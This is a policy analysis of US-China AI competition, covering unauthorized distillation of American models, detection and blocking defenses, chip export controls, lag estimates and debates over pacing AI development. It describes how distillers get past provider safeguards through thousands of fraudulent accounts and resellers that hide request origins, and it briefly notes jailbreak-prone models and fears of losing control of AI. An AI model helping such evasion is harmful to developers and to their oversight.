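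## Whether chips are the only lever

If chips are the only real lever, nothing else the United States does can noticeably lengthen its lead. Stopping distillation is the most promising counterexample, because Chinese developers use distillation to make up for some of the compute they lack.

### How distillation works

A developer sends questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model on the answers. The developer needs to be able to query the strong model but doesn't need its parameters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

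A student model can also learn from the teacher model's reasoning steps, and the teacher can remove errors from other training data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that the teacher can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This grading matters most for hard tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language, where only a very capable model can judge whether the result is correct.

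Many companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute with China is over distilling American models without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

In early 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million, while DeepSeek's share was too small to affect its next model.

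Distillation saves little chip time directly. If Claude had 200 billion active parameters, like the model in the earlier example, generating 400 billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of that model's training compute. The answers are valuable because they demonstrate skills that the American company used far more compute to develop. The student must still start from a good base model, which its developer needs chips to train.

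### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, but call these campaigns the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

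The advisory offers little public evidence for the word *core*. It lists models and skills but doesn't measure how much any Chinese model improved. The agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3.

In July a senior White House official made a more specific accusation against Moonshot, that it had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June and then took it offline for more than two weeks, so Moonshot could probably use it only near the end of Kimi K3's training. Distillation that late could still have made Kimi K3 better at programming, but it can't explain how Moonshot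 built the underlying model.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American developers, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but told US officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters.

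### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party came closer to the official's view, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

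Nobody can cleanly measure the effect of distillation on Chinese models. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full size. Comparing scores doesn't isolate the effect either. CNAS notes that Chinese models are closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be easier to distill, but Chinese developers may also have concentrated on those skills because they are useful.

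Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation matters much less than Washington thinks. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distills other companies' models. In Beren's account, training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a good start before reinforcement learning, which brings larger gains and relies on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently. American companies pay human experts to write worked solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to American models.

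But Beren doesn't address using American models as graders, which would help during reinforcement learning too. China's industry for expert-written training data is also less developed, so a replacement would take time to build.

Epoch AI takes a middle position, guessing that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation may explain only part of the reduction. Distillation also works less well for small models. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a school mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

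A threefold saving would be worth a lot of time. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then:

time saved = log(3) / log(6) ≈ 0.61 years, or about seven months

The formula gives a delay of three months to more than two years at the other rates of algorithmic progress in the earlier table. The actual delay from stopping distillation would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers could hire experts and learn from one another's models. Even so, a delay of a few months would add substantially to a lead of four to eight months, and would be enough to refute the claim that only chips matter.

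### What companies and the government can do

Companies can look for and block suspicious accounts, such as a new one that immediately uses its maximum allowance. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Chinese customers can also buy access through resellers known as transfer stations, whose servers hide where the requests come from. One of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

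The three agencies want American companies to share what they find, because each company sees only its own part of a campaign. For example, OpenAI may not know that a suspicious customer is also using its models through Microsoft's cloud. But cloud providers promise customers privacy, and companies worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what companies may share.

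The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defenses that work on a model's output and found them generally insufficient. A company can go further by hiding its model's reasoning steps. Editing a conversation's history had made those steps easier to extract, and Anthropic restricted users' ability to do so in October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check a model's work.

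It is unclear whether distillation breaks American law. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission that the laws on hacking, copyright and economic espionage might not cover it (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation in April, though Lohn doubted the bill was strong enough. In October, members of both parties proposed federal guidance on how companies can defend themselves (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

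The Entity List is a poor tool for stopping distillation. BIS doesn't treat a model's answers as controlled goods, so a listing doesn't necessarily stop an American company from serving a Chinese one. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, yet the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. CNAS recommends that the president use emergency powers to forbid American companies from serving named Chinese developers, and impose financial sanctions if the distillation continues. That would make the law much clearer, but companies would still have to recognize a Chinese developer using someone else's account.

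The companies' defenses seem to work to some extent. One person familiar with the matter said they caused part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. CNAS also wants strong chip controls, because a developer needs compute to train on the answers it collects.

### Keeping American models from foreign users

American companies already refuse to serve China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than 50% owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese customers had been getting around its earlier ban through foreign subsidiaries. Some individuals get around such restrictions with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

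These bans deny Chinese companies a useful tool, especially for programming, but they do not keep AI out of China, where domestic models are good enough for many tasks. Beijing also blocks American AI services, so both governments are protecting Chinese developers from American competition in their home market.

The US government briefly tried a much broader ban. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company had probably never needed to know its users' nationalities and had no quick way to check them. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the restriction by July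 1 without explaining it.

The order did little against China, whose companies Anthropic had already banned, and left American customers without two of the best models for more than two weeks. It does suggest that the government can cut off access to a model within a day. A narrower order requiring companies to verify the identity of large customers would be more useful against distillation.

A developer can also keep its strongest models private so that nobody can distill them, but it would lose sales that help pay for the next generation of chips. Secrecy also gives China more reason to steal the model. A thief who copied the parameters would skip the training run and need chips only to use the model. Lohn therefore wants federal security standards for developers, and thinks Congress should demand proof that they can protect their technology before helping them with energy or construction.

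### Building faster at home

The United States could also lengthen its lead by helping its own developers move faster. It has far more AI chips than China, but it needs data centers and electricity to run them. Chan told Congress that the International Energy Agency expects American data centers to use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about 9% of national demand. Their average draw would be 49 gigawatts.

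China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. If those plants average a fifth of their maximum output, they supply 86 gigawatts, almost twice what all American data centers would use in 2030. Over four years, China added as much capacity as the entire US grid has.

China is short of AI chips, while the United States is short of electricity to run them. According to the estimate cited earlier, American companies were making 6.89 million AI chips in 2026. If each drew as much power as a B300, together they would need almost 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling. By Chhabra's figures, the United States added less than 40 gigawatts of generating capacity for all purposes in 2024. The 750,000 chips Huawei planned to make in 2026 would draw only 0.45 gigawatts. China could easily supply that, but American companies could end up with chips they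 don't yet have the power to run.

Even where there are enough power plants, a large data center has to wait for the grid operator to study whether the local network can supply it, and then perhaps for new transformers and high-voltage lines. Chan recommends faster permits, more staff and money to process connection requests, and help for manufacturers of electrical equipment. None of these measures requires Beijing's cooperation or gives it an obvious reason to retaliate.

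Building data centers in the US requires the cooperation of American voters, who were the main topic at the event where Himes spoke. The local votes against data centers in November suggest that their cooperation may be harder to get than a federal permit. When a county rejects a data center, the country doesn't necessarily lose compute, because the company can build elsewhere, but the rejection can delay construction by months. If companies build abroad instead, the government also has to worry about who rents the chips there.

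Developers could reduce the opposition by paying for the power plants and lines they need, so that other customers' bills don't rise. That would make data centers more expensive, but companies that plan to spend $650 billion in a year can probably afford it.

### Researchers and research money

When a Chinese researcher moves to an American lab, the US gains expertise that China loses. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

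Visas could therefore work as a lever, and Lohn recommends using them to attract and keep foreign researchers and students. China also recruits from abroad, through the Thousand Talents Program and other efforts, and Lohn says American policies that repelled foreigners have helped it. If the United States admits more students, some may take what they learn back to China. But so many stay that turning them away would probably hurt the United States more.

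Immigration policy is a slow lever and probably a weak one against China in particular. A student admitted in 2027 may not lead important work until the 2030s. China trains so many engineers that losing a few hundred would hardly reduce its total. Losing the few people who know how to run a frontier training project, however, could badly hurt a Chinese company.

More public money for research would also depend largely on chips. Chan told Congress that American universities lack the compute companies have, and that companies now publish less of their best work. He wants a larger federal program to give academics access to compute. Such a program could produce ideas that companies have no commercial reason to pursue, but Chinese developers could read the results too.

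### Talking to Beijing

An agreement could reduce some dangers of AI without either country having to stay ahead. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry has continued to call for cooperation with the US, most recently in its reply to the distillation advisory (Chan Ho-him, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press, 2026).

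Kyle Chan recommends shared safety protocols and a channel for reporting suspicious uses. He points out that a criminal could split an attack between American and Chinese models so that neither company saw enough to recognize it. Chinese models are also easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules, so Americans would benefit if Chinese developers made them harder to trick.

Such cooperation would not lengthen the American lead, and Himes's claim doesn't depend on it. A more ambitious agreement could limit how powerful a model either country trains. That would slow both countries, but each would need to verify that the other was complying. Counting chips and inspecting data centers would be among the most practical ways to do that, so the agreement would also depend partly on knowing where the chips are.

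### Rare earths and other materials

China's own strongest lever is its control of certain materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. It can require export licenses for them, much as BIS does for chips. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

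China's rare earth controls of April 2025, a response to Trump's tariffs, were more effective. Rare earth magnets go into car motors, missiles and fighter aircraft, and some manufacturers had only weeks of supply. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. That month BIS restricted sales of chip design software to China, but it lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a deal in which Beijing agreed to release more rare earths. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the return of H20 sales was also connected to those negotiations.

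Later that year, China's response to the American rule on subsidiaries led both governments to suspend their measures. In each case, the United States gave up a technology restriction within months of imposing it. Measures other than chip restrictions face the same problem. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures over distillation, and sanctions against companies like Alibaba or DeepSeek could provoke the same response.

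China's leverage has limits, though. BIS published its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, two days before Trump and Xi planned to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. Every cutoff also encourages other countries to build their own mines, refineries and magnet factories. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. These projects take years, but a magnet factory is much easier to build than an advanced chip factory. If the United States reduces its dependence on Chinese rare earths before China makes enough good chips, it can use chip restrictions more freely.

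### Which measures slow China

Blocking distillation and protecting models from theft are the main alternatives that would slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones. They could plausibly add months to the American lead, so the claim that chips are the only lever is too strong. But the government has much less control over them than over chip exports. It can refuse a license for 75,000 chips, whereas blocking distillation requires identifying a Chinese developer among millions of legitimate customers.

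More electricity and faster grid connections would speed up American developers but would not reduce the compute Chinese developers already have. Recruiting foreign researchers would mostly have the same effect, though China would lose some talent. Chinese developers would also share some of the American gains as long as they could distill the better models. Faster construction in the US would therefore extend its lead more if American companies protected their models better.

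## How much time chip restrictions can buy

Himes wants the United States to keep its lead for as long as possible, but he did not say how long that might be. A rough estimate based on Rhodium Group's projections is that strict restrictions could put China's computing power about nine months further behind in 2027, but its best models perhaps only three months further behind. The value of those three months depends on how fast AI improves during them and how American developers use them.

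### Two policies

Rhodium Group's projections, published on December 2, 2026, compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent. In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach to China, and Chinese companies can rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. The table gives American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute.

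| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Under the first policy, the American advantage peaks in 2027 and then shrinks. Under the second, it doubles from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030, the output of Chinese factories matters about as much as American policy. The advantage is fivefold whether Washington allows rentals and Chinese production disappoints, or Washington is strict and Chinese production does well.

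Doubling the ratio of American to Chinese compute by 2027 would be fast but is possible, because ending rentals takes away compute that Chinese companies already use. If the ratio starts at 6 and rentals supply a quarter of China's compute, ending all rentals would raise it to 8. It would then reach 12 if American compute grew by half while China's stayed the same.

Refusing to sell new chips works more slowly. In an earlier forecast, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a version of its Blackwell chips, the United States would gain less than four times as much. These ratios cover only one year's additions, so the ratio of total compute changes more gradually. If the United States had 24 million H100-equivalents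 and China had four million, adding 15.5 million and 0.5 million respectively would raise the ratio of their totals from 6 to just under 9.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Beijing would meanwhile continue to build its own chip industry, and the United States would not get the full advantage of strict enforcement.

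The first effects of BIS's November rule on rentals looked more like the strict scenario. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. But these companies were reacting to uncertainty, and shipments could resume if BIS starts approving licenses.

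### From a ratio to a number of years

A compute ratio says how much more one country has, but not how long the other needs to catch up. That depends on how fast compute grows. If it grows 2.5 times a year, it grows 6.25 times in two years, so a country with a sixth of its rival's compute has about what the rival had two years ago. In general:

hardware lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

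At a growth factor of 2.5 per year, a ratio of 6 corresponds to a lag of 2.0 years and a ratio of 12 to a lag of 2.7 years. Doubling the ratio adds about nine months to the lag, whatever the starting ratio.

The growth factor of 2.5 is an illustrative assumption, because Rhodium Group's summary of its scenarios gives no growth rate. The compute used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. China's rented compute will nearly triple by the end of 2027, according to the forecast in ServerNews. Total stocks may grow more slowly. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress expected 6.89 million B300s from American companies in 2026, which would add about 16 million H100-equivalents, for a growth factor of 1.7.

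| Yearly growth factor | Lag at a ratio of 6 | Lag at a ratio of 12 | Time added by doubling the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 16 months |
| 2.5 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 9 months |
| 5 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 5 months |

When growth is faster, the same ratio amounts to a shorter lead. This complicates the case for restrictions, because a boom in American data centers raises both the ratio and the growth rate.

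The formula can use America's past growth to estimate how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now, or China's future growth to estimate how long China will take to reach the current US level. Restrictions reduce China's future growth. If strict enforcement held that growth to 1.7 times a year, and the United States now has 12 times as much compute, China would need 4.7 years to reach the current US level, although the United States would have far more by then.

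Errors in estimates of China's stock matter less than one might expect. If China had twice as much compute as analysts think, the lag would be nine months shorter at a growth factor of 2.5. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts. Even if its share of the server and cooling equipment doubles that figure, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for over a million H100s, well above Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. Adding the difference to China's total would shorten the lag by only a month or two, or somewhat more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient.

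### Why the models are closer than the hardware

A two-year hardware lag seems to contradict the tests in which Chinese models trail by four to eight months. Most of the difference disappears if one includes better algorithms. While China's stock of chips grows, the compute needed to match a given American model also falls, so a Chinese developer approaches that model from both sides:

model lag in years = ln(ratio) / (ln(yearly growth factor) + ln(yearly fall in compute needed))

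With compute growing 2.5 times a year and the compute needed for a given level of performance falling sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues' figure), a developer's effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15 times a year. At that rate, a compute ratio of 6 gives a model lag of about eight months, at the upper end of what the tests found.

| Rhodium Group's projection | Ratio | Hardware lag | Model lag |
|---|---|---|---|
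| Strict enforcement, starting point | 6 | 2.0 years | 8 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 | 2.7 years | 11 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, slow Chinese growth | 17 | 3.1 years | 13 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, fast Chinese growth | 5 | 1.8 years | 7 months |
| Rentals allowed, 2027 | 7 | 2.1 years | 9 months |
| Rentals allowed, 2030, slow Chinese growth | 5 | 1.8 years | 7 months |
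| Rentals allowed, 2030, fast Chinese growth | 3 | 1.2 years | 5 months |

On these assumptions, the doubling in 2027 adds three months to China's model lag. By 2030, Chinese models are further behind under strict enforcement than under the rental policy, by a little over five months if Chinese chip output grows slowly and a little over two months if it grows fast. The restrictions add more to the lag if algorithms improve more slowly. At 2.7 times a year, the second-lowest estimate in the earlier comparison, the doubling adds more than four months.

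The formula assumes that Chinese developers learn every new method at once and that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model. Neither assumption is quite true, and a country that is behind can concentrate its chips on one model. In a post on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of the developers' talent, their skill at exploiting loopholes in the controls, and distillation.

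DeepSeek shows how large these effects can be. By the December estimate cited earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute at the end of 2026. At that ratio, the formula gives a model lag of 16 months, but CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind in April. The ratio may have been smaller then, but probably not small enough to explain the whole difference.

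Some analysts think a lead in chips has produced almost no lead in models. In August 2026, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a broader Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors but only at parity with China in AI models. That rates China's models higher than the government tests do, and it predates the American releases of November. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) put the American lead at nine months by late November, up from a range of three to six months, and linked the increase to the closing of smuggling, rental and distillation at the same time. The new American models probably explain more of the increase than China's lack of chips does, because the lead grew soon after the new rules and a shortage takes months to affect a finished model.

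### If AI speeds up AI research

A few extra months could matter much more if AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group describes a range, from AI that writes ordinary code for its developers to models that build their successors without people. The far end, full recursive self-improvement, is not yet possible but may be near.

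Amodei (2026) thinks the process has begun. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation.

Suppose progress becomes five times as fast once models reach a certain ability, and China reaches that ability eight months after the United States. In those eight months, American companies make as much progress as they would have in 40 months at the old pace. China then speeds up too and stays eight months behind, but the gap in ability is then five times as large. Three more months of delay from strict enforcement would widen that gap by another 15 months of progress at the old pace.

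More chips might also increase the speedup. AI systems that do research run on chips, and they need more chips for their experiments. If the United States has 12 times China's compute, it can run 12 times as many of these systems and experiments, although adding more would eventually help less.

Amodei argued for denying China chips on similar grounds in early 2025. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he expected two AI powers if China could get millions of chips. If it could not, "we'll (at least temporarily) live in a unipolar world". He thought China might come out ahead overall even if its AI were only as good as that of the US, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base.

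Bauschard (2026) calls this argument "more asserted than demonstrated" in *The Race to What?*. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model does not by itself produce missiles, ships or electricity, and that nobody has explained how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant.

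Amodei can't easily dismiss that last question, because his own essay warns about losing control of AI. An early lead in recursive self-improvement could be decisive and still not benefit the leader if it loses control of its AI. If progress stays gradual instead, a three-month delay mostly means that China gets each new ability three months later. That can still matter in hacking, but it would hardly change the balance of power.

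The value of the restrictions also depends on when AI transforms the economy and security. Anthropic expects such AI by 2028. If it is right, the American advantage in the strict scenario would be about 12-fold when it matters most, and China's new factories would have had little time to reduce it. If such AI takes until the mid-2030s, Chinese chip production has time to become more important than anything BIS does in 2027.

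### Using the lead to slow down

The United States could also use its lead to work on safety. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI improvement, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because researchers can now study real failures in capable models. Parekh (2026) reported in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day, and that OpenAI later disclosed it had paused training its most capable models that month.

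If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones can catch up. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others therefore conclude that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down in parallel, so it should restrict chips as tightly as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

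Amodei's own version is a little less absolute. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei says the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills that would restrict China further. He had already told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that export controls and worry about a race "aren't really opposed", because the race he feared was one between equally matched countries.

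The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time several forms of pacing would cost. One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to develop the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates, which have wide margins of error:

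| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks, but the group expects this to postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued.

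The three months that strict enforcement might add in 2027 are therefore enough to offset the first effect of a 60-to-90-day waiting period, but perhaps not the second. The actual reduction in the American lead would probably be smaller. As AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which then have less capable American models to draw on.

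Many safety rules would set the United States back far less than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that outside safety audits and location checks for chips might weaken the US position by another 1% or so. An article in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. The present US lead is already long enough to allow for measures of this kind.

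At the other extreme is the view that no plausible chip policy buys enough time. Lifland thinks making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". In Rhodium Group's most favorable projection, the illustrative model lag is only 13 months. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down. Even on this view, chip restrictions would be useful if negotiations failed.

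### Huang's answer

Huang does not accept that a decisive moment is near. Rhodium Group names him as the leading figure among those who see recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. If he is right, there is no short period when extra compute is especially valuable, and restrictions mainly speed up China's move to its own chips.

Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. He also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A lead in compute would satisfy the second principle whether the ratio was 3 or 17, so Huang disagrees with Amodei largely about how big the lead needs to be.

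Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), an analysis sympathetic to Huang's view, argues that denying China American chips can work only for a limited time and hastens what it was meant to prevent. Himes could agree that the policy can work only for a limited time, since he also expects the US lead to end.

Rhodium Group's scenarios can be used to test the second half. They treat Chinese chip output as uncertain under either policy, but Huang would say that the policy helps determine it. Suppose he is entirely right, and Chinese production grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly if rentals are allowed. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it would be much larger under strict enforcement than with rentals allowed.

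So even on Huang's assumption, strict controls would leave the United States no worse off in compute by 2030. The disadvantage would come later, because China would enter the 2030s with a strong chip industry of its own. Under the rental policy, it would still rely partly on American chips that Washington could cut off. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 has good reason to accept that tradeoff. Huang's policy looks better to someone who expects a contest lasting decades, provided that Beijing allows the dependence to develop.

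### Whether restrictions make an agreement harder

If a slowdown lasting years requires an agreement with China, chip restrictions could make that agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American policy moved from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to slowing China in particular. Beijing could see an American proposal to slow down as part of that policy.

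China's foreign ministry first responded to the calls for pacing by describing them as "fearmongering", which fits this account. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute the reaction partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. They do not think it is permanent, because Chinese companies may start to see dangerous behavior in their own models. There are also obstacles besides the restrictions. Methods for verifying a slowdown are still immature, and Trump had shown no interest in one.

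Limited cooperation has continued despite the restrictions. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took, while chip controls were in force, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a slowdown, unlike a hotline, would require giving up an advantage, and its terms would matter much more to the side that is behind.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes threatening to throttle China's AI development to encourage a deal that restrains both countries. The historian Hal Brands also argues for reciprocal restraint in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026).

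Using chip restrictions as a bargaining tool conflicts with keeping the lead for as long as possible. If Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips whatever China does, its only gain from agreeing to slow down is a lower risk from AI itself. The United States would therefore have to be willing to relax the restrictions in return for a verified slowdown, and so accept a smaller lead. Amodei proposes keeping export controls in place while seeking coordination, but he does not specify what China would get in return.

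A much larger American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable within a year has a reason to act before then, whether by stealing models, sabotaging data centers or threatening Taiwan, where most of the chips come from. That reason becomes stronger as more people in Beijing believe that an early lead is decisive.

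The bargaining strategy is also limited in practice, because Washington can get little in return for chips that Beijing is reluctant to let in, such as the H200. Access to rented chips and chipmaking equipment would probably be worth more to China, because its developers and factories rely on them.

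## Who decides on the restrictions

Himes has no power to slow the flow of chips to China himself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives that power to the president and leaves most of the work to the Commerce Department. Congress has to pass a law to take back any of that power. In early December 2026, it was close to passing one that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

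### What the president and Congress can each do

BIS can issue a rule without asking for comments first and rewrite it a month later. Congress does not have to approve either step. This allowed Trump to announce sales of the H200 in December 2025 and have a rule in place the next month.

More departments take part in decisions on individual licenses. Under a 1995 executive order, State, Defense and Energy can review applications alongside Commerce. If one of them objects to a decision, it can appeal to more senior officials from the same departments, and eventually to the president. The Treasury has no formal role in this process.

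Congress can change the policy by law, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Support for chip restrictions can reach that level. The Remote Access Security Act got 369 votes in the House, where 290 are enough even if every member votes.

Congress can also demand records. The 2018 law lets the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction request license information, which the full committee can then vote to publish. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded records on the enforcement of AI chip controls in July 2026, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Himes is also the senior minority member of a committee, but his committee does not normally handle export controls.

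Hearings and subpoenas mostly depend on the majority. A minority member can question witnesses but usually can't force them to come.

### The Treasury's rule

BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote its November 2026 rule on rented chips. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Rhodium Group calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup", after the Treasury Secretary.

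Bessent began tightening technology policy before the scandal at Nvidia. He proposed broader limits on American investment in Chinese technology on October 22, the day after Himes spoke at Brookings. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Rhodium Group took the proposal as a sign that competition with China would put hard limits on Trump's dealmaking.

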